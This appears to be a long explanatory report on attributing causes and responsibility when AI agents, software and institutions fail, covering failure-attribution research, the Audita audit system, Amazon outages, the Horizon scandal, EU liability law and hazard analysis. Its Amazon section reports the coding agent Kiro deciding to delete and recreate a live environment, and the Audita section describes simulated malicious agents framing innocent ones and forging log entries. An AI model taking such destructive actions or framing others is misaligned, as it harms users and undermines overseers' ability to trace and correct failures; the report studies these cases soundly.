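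The labels also limit what these scores mean. Under the definition of a decisive error, correcting one mistake also corrects the steps that follow it. This favours blaming the first agent to go wrong, even if a later agent had the job of checking its work. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of the benchmark's records, an agent with a supervising or checking role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the one the experts blamed. Silence does not prove that the agent could have caught the mistake, but a label that names only one agent cannot record that possibility.

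### Finding the answer inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether models contain information about the faulty step that does not appear in their answers. They studied seven open models with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. As a model reads a record, each layer produces a list of numbers for every piece of text. The researchers trained a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to score the faulty step higher than the others.

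The probes found the right step more often than the model's own answers did in all 14 comparisons. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe was right on 48 per cent of short records and 29 per cent of long ones, while the best of three ways of questioning the same model was right on 14 and 7 per cent.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing how the model produced its answer. They found some parts of the model that tended to focus on the faulty step and others that strongly influenced which step it named. Passing the step the first group focused on to the second group raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score to 30 per cent on short records and 11 per cent on long ones. This intervention beat every form of questioning in all 14 comparisons.

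The experiment establishes less than the name of the gap implies. The researchers trained the probes on records with the correct step marked, but the models had no such examples when they answered questions. A probe could therefore have learned patterns in the benchmark, such as where in a record mistakes usually occur. The researchers did not compare the probes with a formula that used only the position of each step, which would have shown how much of the gain came from such patterns. The intervention is better evidence that the models contain usable information, although the researchers also used marked records to choose which parts to connect.

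The result may not apply to larger models either. Zheng and colleagues found that the leading commercial models identified the faulty step on 43 to 52 per cent of short records, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the small models, though they argue that this ability does not grow consistently with a model's size or general ability. GPT-5.6 Terra, answering the question directly, did better on short records than any of the probes. It is not known whether such models also contain information they don't use, and a hospital could not check because it has no access to a commercial model's internals.

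### Amazon's outages

Two disputes at Amazon show how the same events can support different accounts of the cause. The first concerned a cost-tracking tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, according to *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the cost-tracking tool was interrupted for 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer, and nobody else had to approve the change.

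Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said that someone had misconfigured access and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that the interruption affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

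These accounts mostly agree about what happened. If both are right, the agent's decision to delete the environment, the excessive permissions and the lack of a second approval were all necessary for the interruption. Each would then be a but-for cause, and the Shapley value would attribute a third of the interruption to each. Amazon's statement correctly identifies one cause, but that does not rule out the agent's decision as another.

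Amazon's stronger argument is that a person or an ordinary program could have done the same. This raises a separate question, whether AI makes such accidents more likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it included no figures in its statement. To test the claim, an outsider would need to know how often AI agents and engineers with similar permissions each delete something important.

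Amazon later required a second person's review for access to live systems. The Decoder suggests that this casts doubt on the claim of user error. The inference is weak, because a review would catch an engineer's mistake as well as an AI agent's.

The second dispute began in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. In one that lasted about six hours, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to Downdetector. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *'Proceed with caution'*.

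Amazon's engineers then met to discuss the outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note also listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. Someone reportedly deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this finding to the Financial Times, while *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes it to CNBC.

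Amazon answered that the incidents were unrelated to one another, that only one involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company still called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineer's mistake affect too much of the site.

The but-for test may support Amazon's view, because without the tool the engineer might have read the outdated wiki and made the same mistake. Even then, the tool would be a cause by Halpern's definition. The engineer followed the tool's advice and did not act on a separate reading of the wiki. If an investigator holds fixed that the engineer did not act on the wiki and removes the tool's advice, the mistake disappears, much as the payment failure did without the power cut.

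The deletion may have removed an embarrassing fact or corrected an early guess that the evidence did not support. The finished investigations would be better evidence than either draft, but outsiders have to rely on leaks and the company's statements.

A trend would also be hard to establish from the incidents alone. If engineers used AI for 60 per cent of their changes, about 60 per cent of outages would follow AI-assisted changes even if AI made no difference. A CodeRabbit review of 470 proposed changes to open-source software, cited by Nolan, found about 1.7 times as many issues in code written by AI as in code written by people. However, CodeRabbit sells code reviews, and it counted issues in proposed changes rather than outages.

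Amazon could respond without settling the dispute. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before making a change. Amazon denied a separate report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Requiring two reviews should reduce errors whether or not AI contributed to them, but it also slows work.

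### Signed records and replay

Du and Chen designed the Audita system for disputes of this kind among groups of AI agents and the robots they control. Each agent, machine or supervisor signs its messages with a private digital key. Every message also states its intended effect and lists the earlier messages that prompted it.

At regular intervals, the system computes a short code from all the messages in a batch and links it to the code for the previous batch. Changing or removing a message would change the code. The robot's maker, the AI provider, the factory, the insurer and the regulator all hold copies of the codes, so none of them can change the record without the others being able to tell.

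After a failure, Audita works through five steps:

1. An investigator defines the harm, such as a robot moving too close to a worker, and the software collects the messages that led to it.
2. It discards commands whose effects never reached the harm, such as one that a safety lock had blocked.
3. It tests the remaining commands with Halpern's 2015 definition and calculates degrees of responsibility. A required action that nobody took, such as an order to halt, can also count as a cause.
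4. It reruns the events without each suspected cause and drops any suspect whose removal does not reduce the risk of harm by a set amount.
5. It checks whether each participant broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance.

The last step separates causation from fault. An agent that broke a rule without affecting the outcome gets a different verdict from one that followed every rule and still contributed to the harm. This matters because a malicious agent can make an innocent one a cause of harm. It could issue a dangerous command only when the innocent agent sends a routine message, so that the harm would not have happened without that message. In 600 simulated attacks of this general kind, Audita always counted the innocent agent as a cause but never found it at fault.

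Researchers tested Audita, a system that traces failures to their causes, on AI agents that solved school mathematics problems. Three agents worked out answers, another combined them, and others planned and checked the work. In 138 of 145 failures, Audita traced the wrong result jointly to an agent that had made an error and the agent that should have filtered it out when combining the answers. A method that identifies only one agent as the cause would have missed the other's role in these failures.

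Audita also assigned degrees of responsibility more accurately than other methods, with an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for a method based on the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model that read the record. But the researchers defined the correct degrees with the same theory of causation and the same duties that Audita uses, so the Shapley-based method would have shown some error even if it had applied its own rule perfectly. Even so, the Shapley-based method had a lower error than Audita, 0.041 against 0.111, with the smallest of the three models the researchers tested.

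The same caution applies to a second test, in which Audita made no errors. Du and Chen simulated more than 1,000 incidents using patterns from 42 public records of robot accidents. Because they had planted the causes and the simulator could repeat every event exactly, the perfect score mainly shows that Audita applies its definition correctly. The results from 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was to blame are more informative. Audita identified no culprit in any of them, while language models named one every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

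When the researchers added forged entries to an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis blamed an innocent participant in all 450 trials. When the messages were signed, the software rejected the forgeries and its verdict did not change. Deleted entries made the verdict less certain, but the system reported what was missing and who had written it.

Du and Chen have not tested Audita on real robots or on systems in commercial use. On the Who&When benchmark, whose failures nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the agent responsible 41 per cent of the time, no better than a language model that only read the logs. So Audita's advantage comes largely from rerunning events, and an institution with only logs would not get the same benefit.

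### What better records cannot settle

Investigators can repeat events exactly only if they control the model. A hospital that rents a model over the internet would have to rerun each case many times and accept a statistical answer. Engineers can test how a software agent would have responded to a different message, but they cannot replay an ambulance crew's decision or a patient's illness.

Some influences on a failure are never recorded, such as a telephone call between two members of staff. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita could no longer detect about 16 per cent of the responsibility, though it did not wrongly assign responsibility to anyone else.

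The computing time also grows quickly with the number of possible causes. Audita could analyse a set of about eight in a second, and each additional cause doubled the time. At that rate, 20 would take more than an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. A failure that spread through forty hospitals could easily involve more than 30, so investigators would have to decide in advance which possible causes to leave out.

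No record can establish what each participant's duties should have been. When researchers changed only the registered duties, leaving the causes the same, the verdict on who was at fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They also proved that an auditor who looks only at the record cannot both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm. This is because an agent may follow every rule and still make an honest mistake, which the auditor could detect only by working out the right answer independently.

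Audita also needs a definite moment at which something goes wrong, so Du and Chen exclude harm that builds up gradually. For the update that raised errors from 2 to 3 patients in 1,000, an experiment would be more useful than a better log. If the provider gave the update to 20 hospitals chosen at random and left the other 20 on the old version, the expected number of errors in a month would be about 180 with the update and 120 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trials. The hospitals could then attribute the extra errors to the update without tracing any messages, provided staff recognised the errors when they occurred. A patient who had waited too long would still not know whether the old version would have made the same mistake.

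## Why responsibility is hard to assign

Investigators sometimes find the cause of a failure but still cannot say who is responsible, because responsibility also depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what duties they had. Many people may each contribute a little, or a machine may do something its makers did not foresee. In other cases, someone who had little control over the result takes the blame.

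### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The term came from the study of government, where so many officials may contribute to a decision that citizens cannot tell whom to blame. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, poor testing and the maker's overconfidence in the machine all contributed, so no one person's mistake explained the whole failure.

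Nissenbaum described three other obstacles, all of which existed long before modern AI. People accept software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer itself, and software companies claim ownership of their programs but refuse liability for them.

Responsibility can be hard to assign even within a single bank. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72, and staff review only payments that score 0.75 or more. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) uses this case to show that the fault could lie in the score, the threshold or the way they interact. If one team built the model and another chose the threshold, each can say that its part worked as intended. Records proving that both teams followed their procedures would not settle whether the procedures were good enough.

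### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make responsibility even harder to assign. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could control it and foresee what it would do. A programmer who writes every rule can do both, at least in principle. A learning machine forms its own rules from experience and may keep changing them after its maker has sold it. Matthias concluded that neither the maker nor the operator can then fairly be blamed, and that the machine can't be held responsible either.

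Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that people make deliberate choices at every stage, including what goal a model learns to pursue, what data it is trained on and how a company uses it. He compares a language model to a die, whose maker chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. Suppose a developer knows that one in 100,000 of its model's medical answers contains dangerous advice, and the model gives 10 million medical answers a month. The developer cannot predict which answers will be dangerous, but it can expect about 100 of them every month.

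This reply is good when the developer knows the error rate, but weaker for new kinds of failure. The developer in the hospital case may never have tested its system on vague descriptions of chest pain, and its responsibility then depends on whether a careful developer would have. Hilbert accepts that responsibility weakens as harm becomes harder to foresee. He also traces each output to the choices of investors, developers, deployers and users, which leads back to the problem of many hands.

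In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that the responsibility gap exists. He argued that holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, asking for their reasons or imposing a penalty, and that when one of these does not fit, another may. People can ask a developer why it released a system whose behavior it could not predict. They can also correct or restrict the machine.

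In the case of the forty hospitals, the provider could explain why it updated the model at every hospital on the same day, and hospital managers could explain why they had no better backup. Both explanations might be reasonable, since the update may have been more accurate on average and the managers may have followed their supplier's advice. Restricting the model would protect future patients but would not compensate those who had already waited too long. Tigard is right that there is usually someone to question, but whether anyone has to answer or pay depends on duties that laws and contracts set in advance.

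### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can protect the reputation of an automated system by absorbing the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators received much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

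Some operators do share the blame when an automated system fails. In 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company. US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. She had some control and failed to use it, while the company had given her a job in which people easily lose concentration.

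A hospital could create a moral crumple zone by requiring a nurse to confirm every score. If the model misranks 3 patients in 1,000 and the nurse confirms 100 scores a day, she will see about one wrong score every three days, among some 300 correct ones. The hospital could fairly blame her for missing it only if she had the time, information and authority to overrule the model.

### Approval rules that leave nobody responsible

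The rules a group uses to make decisions can also create a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which a person is responsible for a bad outcome if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody had such an option, and responsibility is diffused if more than one person did.

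Suppose a hospital discovers a problem with its ranking software, and its rules require both the safety committee and the chief executive to vote to switch it off. Both vote to keep it, and a patient dies. If a party is responsible only for harm it could have prevented alone, neither is responsible, because neither could have stopped the software without the other's vote. Jiang and Naumov give an example with the same structure, in which a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the state governor both support clemency.

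The table shows who is responsible if the committee votes first, the chief executive knows the result and the software then harms someone.

| Rule | Committee | Chief executive | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to switch it off | Keep | Keep | Nobody |
| Both must agree to switch it off | Keep | Switch off | Nobody |
| Both must agree to switch it off | Switch off | Keep | Chief executive |
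| Either can switch it off | Keep | Keep | Both |

Voting in sequence closes the responsibility gap only when the committee votes to switch the software off. It cannot remove diffusion of responsibility, because two people who could each prevent the harm when voting at the same time can still each prevent it when they vote in turn. Diffusion is a problem too, because each person may leave the checking to the other.

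Having the parties decide in a better order sometimes solves both problems, leaving one party responsible rather than none or several. Suppose a hospital and two backup companies each choose one of three data formats, and the backup works only if the hospital's format matches at least one company's. If they choose at the same time and all choose differently, nobody is responsible. If the hospital chooses first and neither company matches it, both companies are responsible because either could have. If the hospital chooses last, it can guarantee a match, so it alone is responsible for a failure.

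Jiang and Naumov proved that such rules are hard to check in general. A hospital with a rule for two people can list every case, but ten people who each make a yes-or-no decision can produce 1,024 combinations, and thirty can produce more than a billion. To rule out a gap, an analyst must confirm that for every combination that ends badly, there is a person with an option that works for every choice the later people might make. This "for every, there is, for every" structure makes the problem Π₃-complete, and computer scientists know no efficient general method for solving such problems. Ruling out diffusion is Π₂-complete, one level lower, and so is ruling out both at once, which the researchers had not expected.

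The definition is also narrow. It does not hold a committee responsible when the committee votes to keep faulty software, even if that vote alone ensures that the software stays on. Jiang and Naumov mention another definition that would. Halpern's test would treat the two votes to keep the software as joint causes of the death, so the cause is clear even though the responsibility is disputed. A hospital could avoid the dispute by giving one named person the power to switch the software off and a duty to explain any decision to leave it on.

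### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. Self-employed postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable under their contracts when Horizon showed money missing. Some of these losses were not real. In 2015, for example, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash delivery four times at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, which made it appear £24,000 short.

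The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded in the first volume of its report that some employees of Fujitsu, which developed Horizon, knew before the launch that the system could show false losses. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this too. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" throughout the life of the first version, which it replaced in 2010. The second version had similar faults, which some employees at both companies also knew about.

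Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales. Public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, reports that more than 900 postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. Thousands of other people were held responsible for losses that had never happened. According to BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*, Williams reported that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and more than 13 may have killed themselves.

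Postmasters complained almost as soon as Horizon arrived, but they could see only the shortfalls in their accounts, and Fujitsu had the technical records. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and, in England and Wales, the prosecutor. Courts there also presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. BCS and other organisations have called for a review of this presumption, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025.

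A court that trusts a generally reliable system can misjudge the odds that a defendant is guilty. Suppose 12,000 branches use a system that creates a large false shortfall at one branch in 1,000 each year, and one postmaster in 1,000 steals a similar amount. There will be 12 false shortfalls and 12 thefts a year. The system is correct for 99.9 per cent of branches, but half the postmasters whose branches show large shortfalls are innocent.

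Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 claimants eventually sued the Post Office together. In 2019, the High Court accepted their main arguments and found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the postmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

Compensation for the Post Office scandal has moved faster than the official account of who was to blame. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that about £1,731 million had been paid to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry can criticise people, but by law it cannot decide whether anyone is liable or committed a crime. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that he had begun sending warnings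 to those he expected to criticise, and that the five remaining volumes of the inquiry's report were still some months away. In November, the inquiry's website still listed only the first volume.

An earlier accounting program, Capture, may have caused similar injustices. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* describes the case of Narinder Aujla, who spent four months in prison after he could not account for £10,000. The Post Office's helpline had told him to carry his losses over to the following week, and the total grew each time he did. The Court of Appeal will decide whether to quash his conviction.

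Horizon was conventional software, not AI. It followed rules that programmers had written, so its errors did not come from learning, and engineers could in principle find them in the code. Matthias's gap does not explain the scandal, because people knew or should have known about the faults.

Solozobov's comparison of automated systems, based on analysis rather than experiments, rates failures of rule-based software as the easiest to reconstruct. Such software is designed in a way that provides five of the six kinds of evidence he considers necessary, while groups of AI agents that delegate work to one another provide none. Horizon was rule-based, and courts still convicted innocent people. The same could happen with AI if the supplier kept the evidence, the institution trusted the output and a contract put the loss on the person with the least control. An AI supplier might also be unable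 to explain the error even if it wanted to.

### One harm in an AI supply chain

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) traces a hypothetical harm through several companies. One company's AI turns doctors' speech into notes, a second company's records system stores them, and a third company's model uses the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

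The speech company releases an update that is better on average but mistranscribes a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis model then underestimates the risk for some patients, and doctors treat them too late. Several hospitals blame the sepsis model and do not renew their contracts with the company that makes it, which may not know that the speech company exists.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing the next one. In this case, the evidence and the power to act would probably lie in different places:

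| | Evidence it probably has | What it could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech company | What changed in the update, and when | Correct or withdraw the update | Admitting the fault may cost it money |
| Records company | Notes from before and after the update | Spot the change and warn the others | It wants to avoid liability for their failures |
| Sepsis company | Its model's inputs and risk scores | Stop using dictated notes | It may not know that the notes changed |
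| Hospital | What happened to the patients | Stop using either product | It may have no good alternative |

Market structure affects which remedies are realistic. If one company owned all three products, it could trace the fault more easily but would have little reason to admit it, and the hospital might be unable to drop one product without losing the others. If the companies were separate, the hospital could buy another sepsis model, but the new model might rely on the same faulty notes. Hopkins and colleagues see an advantage in an independent records company, which can observe both the models and their effects on care. Their analysis is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how often these obstacles arise.

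Contracts can block compensation even when everyone knows the cause. Hopkins and colleagues point out that model providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility. A common term limits a supplier's liability to the fees paid in the past year. If the sepsis company paid £50,000 a year for the transcription and lost £2 million, it could recover at most 2.5 per cent of its loss.

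Conventional software has already led to such a dispute. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike said its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025, a judge allowed much of Delta's case to continue, including a claim of gross negligence. A patient has no such contract with the speech company, but would first have to discover that the company was involved.

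### What the new EU rules change

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses some of these obstacles. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. Liability is strict, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness. They must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

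Suppose a patient suffers lasting heart damage after the hospital's ranking software made her wait. Articles 9 and 10 would help her in several ways:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the software company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. It also does so if she shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
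3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of this kind typically follows from such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The directive's explanatory text gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.
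5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive also helps when there are many contributors. If the software company and the model provider are both liable, Article 12 allows the patient to claim the full amount from either. Article 15 prevents them from using a contract to limit what they owe her. The software company may then try to recover money from the model provider, though a cap in their own contract could still limit the amount.

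The EU's Product Liability Directive excludes many harms. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital cannot use it to recover its own losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. If every bank's AI wrongly rejected an applicant, the applicant would get nothing under the directive. If a scandal like Horizon happened in the EU, a postmaster could not use the directive to recover money paid to cover a false shortfall, but might be able to claim for a resulting psychiatric illness. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

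A hospital that uses the software is not its manufacturer, so a patient who blames the hospital's careless use needs another legal basis. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty caused the AI's output if the claimant proved the breach, that it had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so such claims still depend on the differing laws of the member states.

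### Fault, strict liability and shared funds

Fault-based law makes a company pay if it was careless, and strict liability makes it pay for harm from a defective product. Neither works well when a defect slightly raises the number of errors and nobody can tell which errors it caused. In the example of the forty hospitals that rank 120,000 patients a month, an update raised wrong rankings from 240 to 360. Suppose each wrong ranking costs a patient £30,000, and a court accepts the old error rate as reasonable, so only the increase counts as a defect.

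The update harmed 120 patients a month, at a cost of £3.6 million. But the chance that it harmed any particular one of the 360 patients affected by errors is only one in three. A court that asks whether the update more likely than not caused the harm would reject all 360 claims. If the update had instead raised the number of errors to 720, the chance would be two in three for each patient, and the court could accept all 720 claims, even though the update had harmed only 480 people.

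A pooled fund could pay each patient in proportion to that chance:

| | Payment to each of the 360 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or strict liability, if the court rejects the causal link | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict liability, if the court presumes the link and the company cannot rebut it | £30,000 | £10.8 million |
| Pooled fund that pays by probability | £10,000 | £3.6 million |

A levy of £30 for each patient ranked would cover the cost. The fund would pay the right total, but the 120 patients whom the update harmed would each receive only a third of their loss.

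Hilbert cites several American precedents for dealing with harm that has many contributors. A tax on each vaccine dose finances a fund for people with vaccine injuries, and about 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators share the cost of insurance. The law on polluted sites requires each contributor to pay its share unless it can show that it owes less. People exposed to radiation can receive compensation if the exposure is as likely as not to have caused their illness, a standard that the 360 patients would not meet. Hilbert presents such schemes as adding to fault-based law rather than replacing it.

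AI would be harder to cover than vaccines. The vaccine fund works from a list of recognised injuries, whereas AI can contribute to anything from a missed infection to a lost job. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount, giving them little reason to reduce errors. Charging more for models with higher error rates would help if the fund could measure those rates reliably.

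A fund could also pay people first and recover the money later from those at fault. The UK government is attempting something similar over Horizon, where public money has paid for much of the compensation. According to an October 2025 statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government did not expect to conclude talks with Fujitsu about a contribution until it had received the final part of the inquiry's report. A fund for AI would need access to companies' records to recover its costs, just as the postmasters needed Fujitsu's records to prove their innocence.

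## Analysing hazards before a system is deployed

Lawsuits and compensation funds deal with harm that has already happened. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have methods for finding hazards in advance, and researchers have begun to apply these to AI.

To compare the methods, suppose a benefits agency pays 500,000 people a month, nearly all of them eligible. An AI system compares every claim with other government records and flags claims that look wrong. A caseworker checks each flag. If the caseworker agrees, the agency posts a letter asking the claimant to explain. If no reply arrives within 14 days, the caseworker suspends the payment. Michigan used a similar system, called MiDAS, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015.

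### Fault trees and failure-mode tables

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. To build one, an analyst starts with a harm and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen to produce a result, and an OR gate joins failures that can each produce it alone.

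For the agency, the harm is that an eligible person loses a payment. The analyst might find two ways for this to happen:

- The AI wrongly flags the claim (1 per cent of eligible claims), the caseworker wrongly agrees (20 per cent of wrong flags), and the claimant doesn't reply in time (30 per cent).
- The payment software stops a payment by mistake (1 payment in 10,000).

The chance that a given person loses a payment in a month is then

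0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.0001 = 0.0007

or about 350 people a month. The tree also helps the agency decide what to fix. Perfect payment software would spare 50 people a month, while halving the AI's wrong flags would spare 150.

The result depends on using the right figure at each step. Suppose the agency measured the 20 per cent by giving caseworkers files without the AI's flag. If caseworkers agree with 60 per cent of wrong flags when they can see the flags, the total rises from 350 to 950.

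Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, works in the other direction. The analyst lists the ways each component could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists typical failures in eleven layers of an AI system, from hardware to groups of agents. The first three rows below use failures from that list, with invented scores.

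| Failure | Effect at the agency | Severity × frequency × difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift: employers change how they report pay | The AI flags honest claimants | 7 × 6 × 5 | 210 |
| Silent failure of monitoring | Nobody notices a rise in wrong flags | 6 × 2 × 9 | 108 |
| Retraining on biased data | The AI keeps flagging the same groups | 8 × 4 × 8 | 256 |
| Letters not sent | Claimants miss the deadline | 8 × 2 × 3 | 48 |

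The table is easy to make and update, but its priority numbers are crude. A rare failure that leaves someone destitute (10 × 2 × 3) scores 60, the same as a common nuisance (3 × 5 × 4).

### Harm when every component works

Suppose 1,000 eligible claimants a month move home and have not yet told the agency. The AI detects that their addresses no longer match another register and flags them, as its designers intended. The caseworker confirms that the addresses differ. The letters go to the old addresses, which are still on file, and 80 per cent of the claimants never see them. After 14 days, the caseworker follows the rules and suspends 800 payments.

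This is more than twice the 350 people in the fault tree, yet no component has failed. An analyst who already suspected the problem could add it to the tree. But a search for failures is unlikely to reveal it, because an accurate flag and a correctly addressed letter are not failures. Lin and Zhang's eleven layers wouldn't help much either. They are used to trace how faults spread between layers, but none consists of caseworkers or claimants.

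*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a hospital warning system that might pass an audit for accuracy and fairness. Patients could still be harmed if a doctor trusts an imperfect alert too much or misreads it.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in the early 2000s that accidents result from inadequate control as well as broken parts. She and John Thomas turned this idea into a four-step method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst can begin before any software exists. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) points out that starting this early can avoid expensive changes late in development.

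The first step is to list the losses, not only injuries, that the people involved want to avoid. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking the ethics of AI systems, mentions loss of fairness and reputation. The agency might list three losses: eligible people cannot pay for food or rent, some groups are treated unfairly, and public money goes to people who are not entitled to it.

The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. One hazard is that an eligible person's payment is suspended. Whether this leads to a loss may depend on whether the person has savings or has rent due. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the agency must not suspend an eligible person's payment.

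In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. For the agency, it would contain at least these relationships:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the threshold for flags and the number of staff | Suspensions and money saved |
| Model provider | Updates the model | Complaints from the agency |
| AI system | Flags claims | Caseworkers' past decisions |
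| Caseworker | Suspends or restores payments | The flag, the claim file and any reply |

The table shows that managers see how much money suspensions save but not how many later prove wrong. It also places the AI below the managers and above the caseworkers, although its position may depend on the agency's rules. Rismani and colleagues point out that an alert is advice to a doctor who may ignore it but in effect controls one who must act on it. If caseworkers must justify rejecting a flag in writing but not accepting one, the AI has more control than its official role suggests.

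The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four possibilities, applied here to a caseworker who suspends payments:

| Possibility | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The caseworker doesn't suspend a fraudulent claim |
| The action itself causes a hazard | The caseworker suspends someone who is eligible |
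| The timing or order is wrong | The caseworker suspends a payment before the claimant has seen the letter |
| The duration is wrong | The suspension continues after the claimant has proved eligibility |

The third row covers the people who moved home. The analyst found it by asking about timing, without first having to suspect a problem with addresses.

In the last step, the analyst looks for causal scenarios that explain why someone would take the unsafe action. A caseworker might suspend a payment too early for several reasons:

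- The screen says "letter sent", and the caseworker assumes that the claimant has read it.
- Undelivered letters return to a mailroom that doesn't tell the caseworkers.
- The provider updates the model and the number of flags doubles, so caseworkers have half as long for each one and no time to telephone.
- Caseworkers no longer read flags closely because they see so many, or they are unsure whether they may overrule the AI. Ahmed and colleagues describe both problems in their review of how people work with AI.

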